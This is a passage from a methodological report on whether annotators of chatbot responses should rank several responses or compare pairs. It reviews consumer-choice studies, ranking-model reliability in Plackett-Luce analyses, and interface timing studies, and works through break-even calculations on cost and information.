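*Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2001) is the study that best separates the number of options from their difficulty. The researchers asked 909 members of a Dutch consumer panel to imagine choosing a yogurt for dessert. Everyone first answered eight questions with two yogurts each, described by seven features such as price, fat content and artificial flavouring. The researchers then split the respondents into six groups for another eight questions. One group of 163 chose among four yogurts, another of 137 chose among six, and the others saw two or three. Every question also offered "none of these" as an option.

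Conlon and colleagues estimated a separate scale parameter for each of the 56 questions. From these they calculated how accurately people chose, with a correction for guessing:

accuracy = (chance of picking the best − 1/J) / (1 − 1/J),

where J is the number of options. It is 0 for someone who picks at random and 1 for someone who always picks the option they value most. They also used a second measure that gave partial credit for picking an option nearly as good as the best.

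The noise varied widely from one question to another, but neither measure of accuracy fell significantly as the task grew. People chose less accurately when the yogurts were close in overall value, or when each had a mix of strong and weak points. They chose more accurately when the yogurts tended to be good or bad on the same features. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people notice a larger set and try harder, but don't notice when a particular choice is difficult. They had no direct measure of effort, and they cite earlier work by Haaijer and colleagues suggesting that extra effort is generally not enough to keep accuracy constant.

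The result is weaker than the number of respondents suggests, because the test of task size compared 56 questions rather than the 909 respondents. The larger sets also always came after eight questions with two yogurts, so practice could have hidden a moderate loss of accuracy. The result is still evidence against a sharp drop in accuracy between two and six products.

#### When more noise doesn't change the answer

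Weng and colleagues asked residents of New South Wales, Australia, about plans to restore the Macquarie Marshes, a wetland in the state. The plans differed in the area restored, how often waterbirds would breed, the number of endangered bird species, irrigation jobs and the cost to each household. Some people chose between the current situation and one plan, others chose between the current situation and two plans, and a third group considered three plans. Each person answered eight questions, all with the same number of plans.

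The estimated weights differed significantly between all three groups. But these tests could not separate a change in what people wanted from a change in how randomly they chose. The researchers therefore also compared how much people were willing to pay to restore the marshes to their best historical state, and these amounts did not differ significantly.

We would expect this if set size affects only the scale parameter, c. A household's willingness to pay for an extra bird species is the weight on species divided by the weight on cost. If c falls from 1 to 0.5, both weights halve and the ratio stays the same. Caussade and colleagues likewise found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, and Meyerhoff and colleagues found that allowing for the changes in variance made no significant difference to it. But Chung and colleagues report that the numbers of options and questions can also affect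 willingness to pay.

For chatbot responses, the equivalent would be that rankings and pairs produce scores in the same order and with the same relative spacing, but one format needs more data to estimate them. A developer who pools both formats in one model might still want to estimate a separate scale for each, because otherwise the size of a score gap will depend partly on which format the annotators used for those responses.

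Weng and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Collins and Vossler, who gave participants preferences to act on, so the right answer was known. Participants departed from these preferences more often with three options than with two, but they may not have been more careless. With three options, people voting on a public project can have a strategic reason to back their second choice if their favourite seems sure to lose. Random answers would also be wrong two thirds of the time with three options and only half the time with two.

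It is hard to say how far any of this applies to annotators. In all these experiments people chose one option, whereas an annotator usually has to rank them all. Matching may help an annotator pick the best response, because a set of five is more likely to contain one that stands out, but it doesn't help them rank two mediocre ones. The options were also described by a few facts in a table, while chatbot responses can each run to several paragraphs. If anything, I expect the difficulties to begin with smaller sets.

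### The limit of seven

Short-term memory span is a weak basis for deciding how many responses to show annotators, although it is the source of the common advice to show no more than about seven items. Memory span is roughly how many digits or words a person can repeat after hearing them once. Annotators ranking responses on a screen don't have to repeat anything and can look back at a response they have forgotten, so a limit of seven could be too strict. It could also be too generous, because a response is much more to take in than a digit.

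The choice data don't support a limit of seven either. Chung and colleagues found an optimum of five. In the yogurt study, the largest sets had seven options, including "none of these", and accuracy had not fallen significantly at that size. Neither study included enough larger sets to show whether seven is a threshold. The limit is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't based on preference data showing a drop there.

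People sometimes benefit from seeing far more than seven options together. In the first experiment of *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, every set contained 16 options with an objectively correct order, so the researchers could measure the quality of people's decisions directly. People made better decisions when the options appeared together than when they appeared separately. They also did better when choosing between options than when rating how happy each would make them, and did worst when putting a hypothetical price on each. This is evidence against the idea that a smaller display is always better, though it doesn't show that ranking 16 chatbot responses would work well.

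### Reading, position and careless answers

Finding the best item takes more work as the set grows. Conlon and colleagues counted the fewest mental steps, such as reading a feature or comparing two values, needed to identify the best yogurt with certainty. When each yogurt had seven features, this took 41 steps for two yogurts, 83 for four and 125 for six. A full ranking takes more steps because the annotator also has to order the other items.

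When responses are long, annotators may forget details of the earlier ones by the time they read the later ones. After reading four explanations of why the sky is blue, an annotator may remember the first only as "fairly clear". They can reread it, which takes time, or rely on that vague impression, which adds error. Relying on the impression would lower the scale parameter, but rereading would not necessarily do so. An experiment that puts annotators under time pressure may therefore find a larger effect of set size than one that doesn't.

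Someone who finds the task too much can also stop judging. In a survey about wetlands, they can keep choosing the current situation. An annotator who must submit a full ranking doesn't have that option, but can leave the responses in the order they appeared in. Atsusaka (2023), in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, found signs of something similar among voters. In survey experiments on three 2022 American elections that used ranked ballots, he varied the order of the candidates' names. The order affected the rankings in ways that earlier research couldn't fully explain. Atsusaka proposed that some people fill in the ballot in a geometric pattern instead of ranking the candidates by their sincere preferences.

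Careless answers distort the results most when every annotator sees the responses in the same order. Suppose that 10% of annotators rank from top to bottom without judging, and the rest prefer A to B 73% of the time. A will win 76% of the time if it is always shown above B, but only 66% if it is always shown below. Shuffling the responses for each annotator brings the figure to 71% (own calculation). The careless answers no longer favour either response, but they still make the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

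Shuffling also makes these careless answers easier to detect in rankings than in pairs. If the order on the screen is random, a sincere ranking of four responses will match it one time in 24, or about 4% of the time, regardless of what the annotator prefers. If 10% of the rankings match, about 6% of all rankings are probably careless (own calculation). With seven responses, a sincere ranking matches only once in 5,040 times, so even a few matches are suspicious. In pairs, a sincere annotator picks the left response half the time, so a single answer can't reveal carelessness, and even ten left answers in a row have a probability of one in 1,024. This check doesn't catch people who shuffle the list at random before they submit it.

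### When a third item changes the preference

Showing more items can also change which of two responses people prefer, even if they judge as carefully as before. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both rule this out. Suppose people shown only A and B choose each half the time, and we add a response C that is half as attractive. Under Plackett-Luce, A and B should now get 40% each and C 20%. But if everyone who chooses C would otherwise have chosen B, the result is 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Among people who choose A or B, 62.5% now choose A.

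Researchers usually produce such an effect by adding a decoy, an option that makes one of the others look better. Stanley and Wedell (2024), in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, point out that these studies typically use only three options, while many real decisions, such as shopping online, involve many more. We therefore can't infer from decoy effects in a set of three how strong they would be in a ranking of seven or nine responses.

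Shubatt and Yang (2024) offer an explanation that also fits the yogurt results. In their model, the difficulty of a comparison depends on the trade-offs between the options. Two options are easier to compare if they are similar feature by feature, or if one is close to being at least as good as the other in every respect. The model can account for some preference reversals and for context effects, in which the other available options influence a choice.

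Suppose response A explains briefly and clearly why the sky is blue, B is longer but more thorough, and a third response is a copy of A with a factual mistake. Comparing A with the copy is easy, because A is better in one respect and the same in all others. Comparing B with either of them means weighing thoroughness against brevity. An annotator who is unsure whether A or B is better can still see that A is better than the copy, and this might lead them to choose A. Chatbot developers often sample several responses to a prompt from the same model, so near copies like this could be common in their data.

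A third response may sway every annotator's choice between the other two in the same direction every time, so neither retests nor agreement between annotators would reveal the effect. A lower scale parameter can't represent it, because it can shrink a gap between two scores but can't create one where people are evenly split. To detect the effect, researchers have to show the same two responses alone and alongside different responses, and check whether the odds of choosing one over the other stay the same.

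## Whether lower places in a ranking are less reliable than the top

An annotator may choose the best of four responses carefully and then quickly order the other three. The ranking would look normal, but its order of third and fourth place would be less reliable than its order of first and second. Researchers who study consumer choice have tested for this since the early 1980s and have often found that people seem less consistent further down the ranking. However, their usual test can give the same result even when people are equally careful at every place.

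### Treating a ranking as a series of choices

The test treats a ranking as a series of choices, as the Plackett-Luce model does, so a ranking of four responses gives three choices. Allison and Christakis (1994) recount in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* that economists and marketing researchers developed this model independently. The marketing researchers called it the exploded logit model because it "explodes" one ranking into several choices.

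Researchers estimate the scores from the first choices alone, then from the second choices, and so on. If the model is right and people are equally careful throughout, the estimates should differ only by chance. If the gaps between scores all shrink by the same proportion, the later choices look noisier, and a separate scale parameter for each choice can represent this. The chance of picking response i at choice m is then

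exp(c_m s(i)) / Σ exp(c_m s(j)),

where the sum runs over the responses still unranked, and c₁ is 1 by convention.

Suppose A, B, C and D have the invented scores used earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0), and the scale parameter falls from 1 at the first choice to 0.75 at the second and 0.6 at the third. After A is chosen, the chance of correctly picking B from the remaining three is 59%, compared with 67% if the parameter had stayed at 1. The chance of then picking C over D is 65% instead of 73%, and the chance of getting the whole order right is 25% instead of 31% (own calculation).

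As with sets of different sizes, researchers can't simply compare success rates, because this annotator still gets the last choice right slightly more often than the first (65% against 64%). They usually fit the data twice, once with a single set of weights for all the choices and once with a separate set for each choice, and compare the fits. If the separate sets improve the fit by more than chance would explain, they reject the hypothesis that people ranked consistently.

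Another version of the test compares the first choices with the full rankings. The manual for the statistics program Stata does this in its entry on the *cmrologit* command, using eight rankings of job applicants by personnel managers. The estimated weight of good grades was 1.51 from the first choices and 1.87 from the full rankings, but the standard error of the first figure was 1.11. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.67). The manual warns that tests of this type often have little power, and with only eight rankings, this one could easily miss a large drop in care at the lower places.

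### The evidence for falling care

In 1982, Chapman and Staelin published a method for using rankings to estimate choice models more efficiently. According to Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Chapman and Staelin also found that the estimated weights changed significantly with the number of places included, as did several later studies.

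In *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed that the weights often shrink steadily as each lower place is added. They introduced the model with a scale parameter for each choice and suggested using only the top few places. But they gave no general rule for how many places to use, because their results depended on the products and the number of options.

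In *Analysis of the Reliability of Preference Ranking Data* (1992), Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi reported that the weights on most features shrank in the lower places, but the constants, which represent an option's general appeal apart from its listed features, could shrink or grow. A falling scale parameter alone can't explain this, since it would shrink the weights and constants by the same proportion. They argued that treating a ranking as something people construct through a sequence of choices requires a different theory of behaviour from treating it as a report of an order they already have in mind.

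Most researchers took these results to mean that ranking several items is tiring or difficult, and that people find it easier to pick their favorite than to order the rest.

### How careful people can fail the test

Yan and Yoo objected that the test also depends on the distribution of people's errors. If a person forms one impression of each item and ranks the items by these impressions, Plackett-Luce describes the rankings correctly only if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. With another distribution, the estimated weights can change from one place in the ranking to the next even though the person uses the same impressions throughout.

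They illustrated this with three items whose true scores are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. We can call them A, B and C. If the errors follow a uniform distribution, which makes every value within a fixed range equally likely, 96 typical rankings divide up as follows:

| Ranking | Number out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

In the 96 rankings, A comes first 64 times, B 25 times and C 7 times. Under Plackett-Luce, these counts imply that people prefer B to C 78% of the time, but of the 64 people who put A first, only 44, or 69%, put B above C. Across all 96 rankings, B is above C in 69, or 72%, which is exactly how often these people would prefer B if they saw only those two items (own calculation). An analyst who trusts the model would wrongly conclude that the people who put A first became careless after that choice.

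Part of the discrepancy arises because uniform errors lack the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail, so weaker items win by chance less often. C therefore rarely comes first, and the analyst mistakes this for a wide gap between B and C. The choices are also linked, because someone who put A first is a little less likely than average to have had a very good impression of B, and this reduces B's lead over C. The winner's identity is independent of the order of the others only with Gumbel errors.

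When Yan and Yoo fitted the model to the first choices, the scores of A and B relative to C were 2.21 and 1.27. When they used the full rankings, the scores fell to 1.85 and 0.88. The example can also reproduce the mixed pattern in Ben-Akiva and colleagues' constants. If we measure the scores relative to B instead, A's lead grows slightly from 0.94 to 0.96, while C's deficit shrinks from 1.27 to 0.88.

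The model fitted to the full rankings also gave slightly wrong chances of coming first. It gave C a 10.3% chance, when the true figure was 7.3%, and A a 64.9% chance instead of 66.7%. Fitting the model to the first choices alone reproduced the true chances exactly in this example.

Yan and Yoo then generated 10,000 samples for each of several simulated tasks, with every simulated person ranking strictly by their impressions. One task had three items and another had five. A third used four electricity suppliers, with scores based on real survey answers. The results for Gumbel and normal errors were:

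| Items and rankings per sample | Errors | Scale at 2nd choice | Scale at 3rd choice | Scale at 4th choice | Samples in which the test rejected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items, 500 rankings | Gumbel | 1.01 | – | – | 5% |
| 3 items, 500 rankings | Normal | 0.67 | – | – | 78% |
| 5 items, 500 rankings | Gumbel | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 5% |
| 5 items, 500 rankings | Normal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 95% |
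| 4 suppliers, 1,195 rankings | Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.01 | – | 5% |
| 4 suppliers, 1,195 rankings | Normal | 0.75 | 0.59 | – | 99% |

The test wrongly rejected consistency in about 5% of samples with Gumbel errors, which is the expected rate, but in nearly all samples with normal errors in the larger tasks. The scale parameters for the four suppliers are almost the same as in the example of a careless annotator above, even though the simulation included no careless annotators. More data makes the problem worse, because the test is more likely to detect that the errors aren't Gumbel. With three items, it rejected consistency in 20% of samples of 100 rankings and 78% of samples of 500.

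The false pattern was weaker when the scores differed more relative to the errors, and stronger with a mixture of two bell curves. These results are good evidence that a falling scale parameter doesn't prove carelessness. They don't measure how careful real people are, and a real drop in care could exist alongside the false pattern.

### Ranking from the worst up

Plackett-Luce also gives different results depending on which end the ranking starts from. Choosing the worst item first, then the worst of the rest, isn't equivalent to using the same model with the signs reversed, because the Gumbel distribution isn't symmetric.

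Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. An annotator who ranks from the best down gives the order B, A, C 22% of the time and A, C, B 18% of the time. If they rank from the worst up, the two percentages swap (own calculation). The correct order has a 49% chance either way. An annotator who starts at the top therefore confuses the top two items more often than the bottom two, and the reverse is true for one who starts at the bottom.

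The Stata manual models eight managers' rankings of six applicants in two ways, assuming either that the managers ranked from the best down or that they ranked from the worst up. Good grades had a weight of 1.98 in the best-down version and 1.21 in the worst-up version. The weight of a year's work experience changed less, from 2.32 to 2.15. Two standard measures of fit favoured the best-down version, but with so little data that is weak evidence that the managers ranked that way.

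An annotator who fills in a ranking from the bottom up can seem careless when they are not. If they took equal care at every place, the usual analysis from the top down would give a scale parameter for the second choice roughly half that for the first (own calculation, with scores of 2, 1 and 0).

People might also settle the best and worst items first and leave the middle until last. This seems natural, but there seems to be little direct evidence on the order in which people fill the places. The Extended Plackett-Luce model, described in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling* (Mollica and Tardella, 2022), has an extra parameter for this order, whereas the standard model assumes that people go from top to bottom. Developers who collect rankings on a screen could record each move an annotator makes instead of inferring the order. If people do fill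 the middle places last, a scale parameter that falls steadily from first place to last would put the noise in the wrong part of the ranking.

### Telling carelessness from a wrong model

One way to separate the two explanations is to replace the Gumbel errors with normal ones. Nair, Bhat and colleagues did this in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, using a probit model that accounts for how earlier choices affect later ones. In simulations with eight items, when the simulated errors were normal, uniform or logistic, the probit weights shrank much less down the ranking than the Plackett-Luce weights did. When the simulated errors were Gumbel, the probit weights grew down the ranking.

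Nair and colleagues then tried both models on two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. When Plackett-Luce was fitted with a scale parameter for each choice, the scale fell significantly at three of the four choices after the first, using a lenient 10% threshold. The probit model showed a smaller fall that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers took this as very strong evidence that the fall came from using the wrong model. I think they overstate the evidence, because 91 rankings may be too few to detect a moderate loss of care. The probit model could also hide a real loss if the errors were closer to Gumbel.

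In the other, more informative survey, bus operators in Hong Kong produced 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses, based on features such as fuel, price and range. The scale parameter fell significantly in the probit model too, though much less than in Plackett-Luce. The operators probably ranked the lower places somewhat less reliably, and Plackett-Luce exaggerated the drop.

Yan and Yoo wanted a test that didn't assume a particular error distribution. Hausman and Ruud had already tried an early version on continuous features and found some evidence that the weights stayed stable. In *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (2019), Yan and Yoo proposed a more general method that, with full rankings, allows people to differ in their weights and the errors for different options to be related. Its estimation error shrinks only with the cube root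 of the number of rankings, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

A simpler approach would be to collect some separate pairs as well. If C and D usually come last, researchers can count how often people put C above D anywhere in the ranking, and compare this with how often they prefer C when they see only those two. If people rank by their impressions, the two rates should be equal, whatever the distribution of their errors. If people order the bottom carelessly, the rate in the rankings will be closer to 50%. Showing four responses instead of two may also make people less consistent, so researchers should run the same check on A and B, an equally difficult pair at the top. A larger shift toward 50% for C and D than for A and B would be evidence of carelessness at the bottom.

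Researchers who have only rankings can fit Plackett-Luce from both ends. In the example with 96 rankings, the scale parameter falls by the same amount from either end, because uniform errors are symmetric and the scores are evenly spaced. Suppose instead that people follow Plackett-Luce but their scale parameter really halves after the first choice. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, fitting from the top gives 0.5 for the second choice, while fitting from the bottom gives about 0.8 (own calculation). A much steeper fall from the top than from the bottom therefore points to carelessness about the lower places. This check can fail if people sometimes badly underrate good items, since errors with a long lower tail would also produce a steeper fall from the top.

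### What to do with the lower places

A developer who doubts the lower places can analyse only the first few choices. Under Plackett-Luce, this doesn't bias the scores, but it discards information. For four equally good responses, the first choice alone keeps 39% of the information in the full ranking, and the first two choices keep 74%. For nine responses, the first three choices keep only 42% (own calculation). The lower-ranked responses must stay in the data as losing options in those choices, because removing them would bias the scores, just as keeping only neighbouring pairs does.

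Lower places in a ranking are worth keeping even when they are fairly noisy, as long as we know how noisy they are. If the scale parameters for the first, second and third choices are 1, 0.75 and 0.6, a ranking of four equally good responses gives as much information as 2.6 separate pairs, compared with 3.8 if all three parameters were 1. The first choice alone gives as much as 1.5 pairs (own calculation).

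Another option is to keep every place and estimate a scale parameter for each choice. Yan and Yoo object to this as a description of behaviour, because it requires people to form new impressions at every choice instead of ranking from a single set. It may still be useful for prediction. In Nair and colleagues' simulations, adding lower places improved predictions of the winner when each choice had its own scale parameter, for every error shape they tried. With ordinary Plackett-Luce, adding lower places made those predictions worse when the errors weren't Gumbel. But the extra parameters make the estimates more variable, and in the gaming survey they worsened predictions of last place.

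Splitting the rankings into all their implied pairs largely avoids the problem with the error shape. This method depends only on how often one item is ranked above another, and with normal errors those rates are almost the same as under Bradley-Terry. It also works well in the example with uniform errors, where A is above B in 72% of the rankings, B is above C in 72%, and A is above C in 87.5%. A Bradley-Terry model can match all three figures to within half a percentage point (own calculation). Developers who split their rankings therefore have less reason to worry about Yan and Yoo's objection than those who use the full likelihood. However, splitting the rankings won't correct for annotators being careless about the lower places.

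Giving each choice its own scale parameter also brings the full likelihood closer to splitting the ranking into pairs. For four responses with equal starting scores, the full likelihood separates neighbouring places by 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00 without scale parameters, and by 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60 with parameters of 1, 0.75 and 0.6 (own calculation).

All these methods assume that annotators are equally able to rank, which may not be true. Suppose 30% of annotators can pick the best of four responses but then order the rest at random, while the other 70% rank carefully throughout. If the responses have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, annotators overall will pick B, the second-best response, from the remaining three 57% of the time. This is about the same rate as if everyone's scale parameter had fallen to 0.68 (own calculation). A developer who applies this average to everyone gives too little weight to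 the careful majority's answers and too much to the random ones.

Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, designed a model that sorts people into hidden groups by how much of the ranking they can do, and estimates the groups and the preferences together. In a 2007 version of the paper, van Dijk and colleagues reported simulations and a survey application in which the method was clearly more efficient than using only first choices, as long as some people could rank further. It also avoided the bias that comes from trusting everyone's full ranking.

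The method is a version of Plackett-Luce, so it may still attribute errors to a lack of ability when their pattern differs from the one the model assumes. Unlike researchers who run one-off surveys, developers often have the same annotator rank responses to hundreds of prompts. They can repeat some of these prompts to measure directly how consistently each person orders the lower places.

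## The time and effort of one judgement, and when a larger set pays

An annotator needs longer to rank four responses than to compare two, and the developer pays for the extra time. Rankings are therefore worth the money only if they provide more information than the pairwise comparisons the annotator could have made in the same time.

### A break-even rule

As calculated earlier, a full ranking of K equally good responses is worth 2(K − H_K) separate pairs, multiplied by the square of any drop in the scale parameter. Let s be the scale parameter for rankings divided by the scale parameter for pairs, and let t be the time a ranking takes divided by the time a pair takes. Ranking is the better use of the time if

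s² × 2(K − H_K) > t (own calculation).

Suppose an annotator needs 30 seconds for a pair and 75 seconds for a ranking of four, so t is 2.5. If s is 0.9, the ranking is worth 0.81 × 3.83 = 3.1 pairs, more than the 2.5 pairs the annotator could judge in the same time. If s is 0.8, the ranking is worth slightly less than 2.5 pairs, so collecting pairs is the better use of the annotator's time.

The simplest assumption is that each response adds the same amount of time, so t is K/2. The rule then gives the same thresholds as the earlier comparison for an equal number of responses shown. The last column of the table is for an annotator who picks the better of two responses 75% of the time when judging pairs. It shows how low this accuracy can fall when the annotator ranks responses instead, before pairs become the better choice (own calculation).

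| Responses ranked | Worth in pairs if s is 1 | Pairs judged in the same time | Break-even s | 75% can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 71% |
| 4 | 3.83 | 2 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 7 | 8.81 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 67% |
| 9 | 12.34 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 66% |

Larger sets can lose more consistency before they become less efficient than pairs, but they are also more likely to reduce consistency. Suppose that each response after the second lowers the scale parameter by 5%. Rankings of five would then provide the most information per minute, about 60% more than pairs, while rankings of nine would provide only 34% more. If each extra response lowered it by 10%, the best size would be three or four, which would provide about 26% more than pairs, and rankings of seven would provide less than pairs (own calculation). Both rates are invented for illustration.

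The rule assumes that all responses are equally good, so it somewhat understates the value of rankings. For four responses with invented scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the break-even s falls from 0.72 to about 0.59 (own calculation), because pairs with an obvious winner lose less to overlap, as noted earlier, and to extra noise.

Two other simplifications favour rankings. The rule counts only what a developer learns about responses to one prompt, but a reward model has to work on many prompts. In the time an annotator takes to rank four responses to one prompt, they could judge two pairs from different prompts. The rule also leaves out fatigue. Annotators may rank carefully for 20 minutes and then slow down or become careless, and the available timing studies lasted at most about an hour per format.

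### Timing summaries and photographs

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, dated 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues timed people as they gave feedback to a program that produced summaries of a news article or versions of a photograph with different colours. The program used each participant's judgements to decide what to show next, for up to 20 rounds, although participants could stop earlier if they were satisfied.

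Each participant used one of six interfaces. In two of them, participants rated either a single option with a slider or several options with a slider each. In the third, they chose between two options or called a tie. In the other three, they ranked several options by dragging them into place. One of these required a strict order, and another allowed ties. The last, which we can call the labelled ranking, also allowed ties and had participants place the options on a scale of labels from "Terrible" to "Excellent". The rankings seem to have contained four options, because the time per screen was about four times the time per option.

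Screens with several options took longer than pairs, as expected. In Ou and colleagues' table, the time per option was similar in pairs and rankings for summaries, but not for photographs. People spent about 19 seconds per summary in pairs and 18 seconds in the labelled ranking. For photographs, they spent about 3.4 seconds per option in pairs and 5.5 seconds in the labelled ranking, a statistically significant difference. Ou and colleagues nevertheless write that the time per option did not differ significantly, which would support the assumption that t is K/2. The times in seconds are this report's own calculation from the table's coefficients, which are for 1 divided by the time, so a positive coefficient means a faster answer.

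The table may contain mistakes, because some of its photograph figures are identical to the summary figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the figures used here come from a different part of the table and are consistent with each other, since for both tasks the labelled ranking's time per screen is four times its time per option.

If we take them at face value, the two tasks give very different break-even points (own calculation):

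| Task | One pair | One ranking of four | Time ratio t | Break-even s | 75% can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40 s | 67 s | 1.7 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Photographs | 7 s | 22 s | 3.1 | 0.90 | 73% |

People could be a good deal less consistent when ranking summaries than when comparing them in pairs and still provide more information per minute, but for photographs even a small loss of consistency would make pairs the better choice. At the £9 an hour that Ou and colleagues paid, comparing a pair of summaries costs 10p. Ranking four costs 17p, or a little over 4p for each pair's worth of information if s is 1. For photographs, a pair costs 1.8p and a ranking costs about 1.4p for each pair's worth.

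The tasks probably differ because people have to read each summary, which takes most of the time in either format. They can take in two photographs at a glance and click on one, while a ranking requires them to compare four similar images and drag each into place. Chatbot responses are more like the summaries, so ranking may suit them too.

#### Why the time ratios are uncertain

The program for pairs and rankings was designed to include the best option so far in the next set it showed. After the opening rounds, a pair therefore often contained only one new option, while a ranking contained three. Participants who recognised the old option could skip half the reading in a pair but only a quarter in a ranking. This makes pairs look faster than they would be for an annotator who has never seen any of the responses.

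The exclusions may have had the opposite effect. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360, or 57%, with 30 people for each interface and task. They dropped people who had inconsistent personal details or poor records on the recruitment site, and those who spent less than three seconds on a screen of summaries or one second on a screen of photographs, however many options it showed. Someone who rushes is more likely to fall below three seconds with two summaries than with four, so the rule could have removed more of the fastest people from the pairwise group.

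The labelled ranking also allowed ties, so it isn't quite a full ranking. The strict ranking took about as long, but people who used it for summaries ticked "I don't know" about seven times as often as those who used the labelled ranking (own calculation from the coefficients). Some may have had no other way to show that two summaries seemed equally good. The program discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so a ranking with several of these would provide less information than the 3.8 pairs in the rule.

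#### No clear winner

Differences in speed between interfaces matter less if one leads to better results. Ou and colleagues conclude that the labelled ranking outperformed the other interfaces on both tasks. Their main measure was the program's estimate of how much participants valued the options it produced.

For pairs, the numbers don't support this conclusion. The coefficient comparing pairs with the labelled ranking is 0.229 for summaries and −0.170 for photographs, both statistically significant. The signs are opposite, so each format did better on one task, whichever format a positive coefficient favours. On the usual reading, pairs did better on summaries and the labelled ranking on photographs.

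Even those results may reflect the software more than the people, because ratings, pairs and rankings each had a different optimizer, the part of the program that chooses the next options. Ou and colleagues extended the optimizer for pairs to handle rankings and checked on artificial problems that each optimizer beat random search. This doesn't show that the optimizers make equally good use of human answers. The value estimates also came from the optimizers, so they are a poor basis for comparing the three methods.

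If a ranking of four is worth nearly four pairs, people who rank should need fewer rounds to reach a satisfactory result, so the number of rounds is another indirect test. Ou and colleagues report no significant difference overall, although one comparison for photographs suggests that people needed more rounds with pairs than with rankings that allowed ties. However, every task began with four rounds of more or less random options, and people stopped after about seven rounds for summaries or nine for photographs (own calculation from the coefficients), which left few rounds in which a difference could appear.

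Participants were about equally satisfied with pairs and the labelled ranking. For photographs, those who used the labelled ranking rated their feedback about 14 points clearer on a 100-point scale, but for summaries there was no such difference. These ratings don't show whether the judgements were consistent, and the study didn't measure repeat agreement, so we can take t from it but not s. Consistency would have been worth measuring, because Ou (2023), in *The Intelligence in the Loop*, found that inconsistent and unstable preferences are common in systems of this kind.

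Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when people need to decide quickly, and the labelled ranking when a developer can ask only a few questions. This advice is reasonable when questions are limited, but most chatbot developers pay for annotators' time. For them, a ranking that takes three times as long as a pair has to be more than three times as informative to be the better choice.

### Ranking images and treatment plans

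Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference in time in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*. They compared pairwise judgements and rankings with Active-MoSH, a method that lets people search for a good compromise between competing goals by adjusting targets and limits. They asked 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose a magazine cover from AI-generated images that varied in realism and vividness.

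On average, a pairwise judgement took 2.8 seconds and a full ranking took 11.5 seconds, so t was 4.1. Ranking only the best three took 16.7 seconds, perhaps because people first had to decide which images to rank. At that ratio, a ranking of four images wouldn't be worth the extra time even if people were just as consistent as with pairs. A ranking of five would be worth it if s stayed above 0.87, and a ranking of six if s stayed above 0.76 (own calculation).

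These averages are rough. The standard deviation for full rankings was 12.3 seconds, larger than the average of 11.5 seconds. Times can't be negative, so some rankings must have taken much longer than the rest, perhaps because a worker looked away from the screen. A typical ranking probably took less than the average. With so much variation and so few workers, the difference between the two kinds of ranking could be due to chance.

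The workers nevertheless found full rankings less tiring than pairs, rating them 2.25 and 2.75 respectively on a five-point scale of mental effort. Time is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task feels. Pairs may feel harder because workers have to keep starting again with new images, whereas ranking lets them stay with one set. The difference is only half a point, though, and Chen and colleagues tested each format against Active-MoSH rather than against each other.

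Chen and colleagues then used these times in a simulation, counting a pair as one unit of time and a full ranking as four. They scored each format by how close it came to the best available option, with 1 being perfect. On an engineering problem, pairs scored 0.97 and full rankings 0.92. On a radiotherapy problem, pairs scored 0.77 and full rankings 0.80. Both differences are within the margin of error.

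This is roughly what the break-even rule predicts. The simulated people made equally large errors in both formats, so s was 1, and a ranking of four is worth 3.8 pairs and takes as much effort as four. The rule doesn't strictly apply, because the simulation chose the most informative questions it could and measured the quality of the final choice instead of the precision of the scores.

They also gave a real expert 30 minutes to find good radiotherapy plans for patients with cervical cancer. Each plan had to balance the dose to the tumour against the dose to five healthy parts of the body. A score of 1 meant a plan about as good as the one doctors had approved. Over three patients, the expert averaged 0.82 with full rankings and 0.80 with pairs. These results give no sign of a large advantage for either format. Comparisons of the two formats with a real person and the same time limit are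 rare, but one expert and three patients are too few to show which is better.

### Choosing between two groups

People can judge a larger set without ranking it. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built an interface where people compare two groups of video clips of a simulated robot learning to move, and choose the better group. A chart sorts the clips by similarity, so a person can select a whole group with one click, and can remove clips that don't belong or move them to the other group.

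Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, teaching a one-legged robot to hop. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the groups. The error rate, measured against the robot's true objective, was slightly lower, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%. This works out to 91% more correct preferences in the same time (own calculation).

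This result is about choosing between two groups of eight clips, not ranking all 16. The choice is a single answer that carries at most one bit of information, while a ranking orders every clip relative to the others and could carry up to 44 bits. The choice doesn't show the order within either group, or that every clip in the better group is better than every clip in the other.

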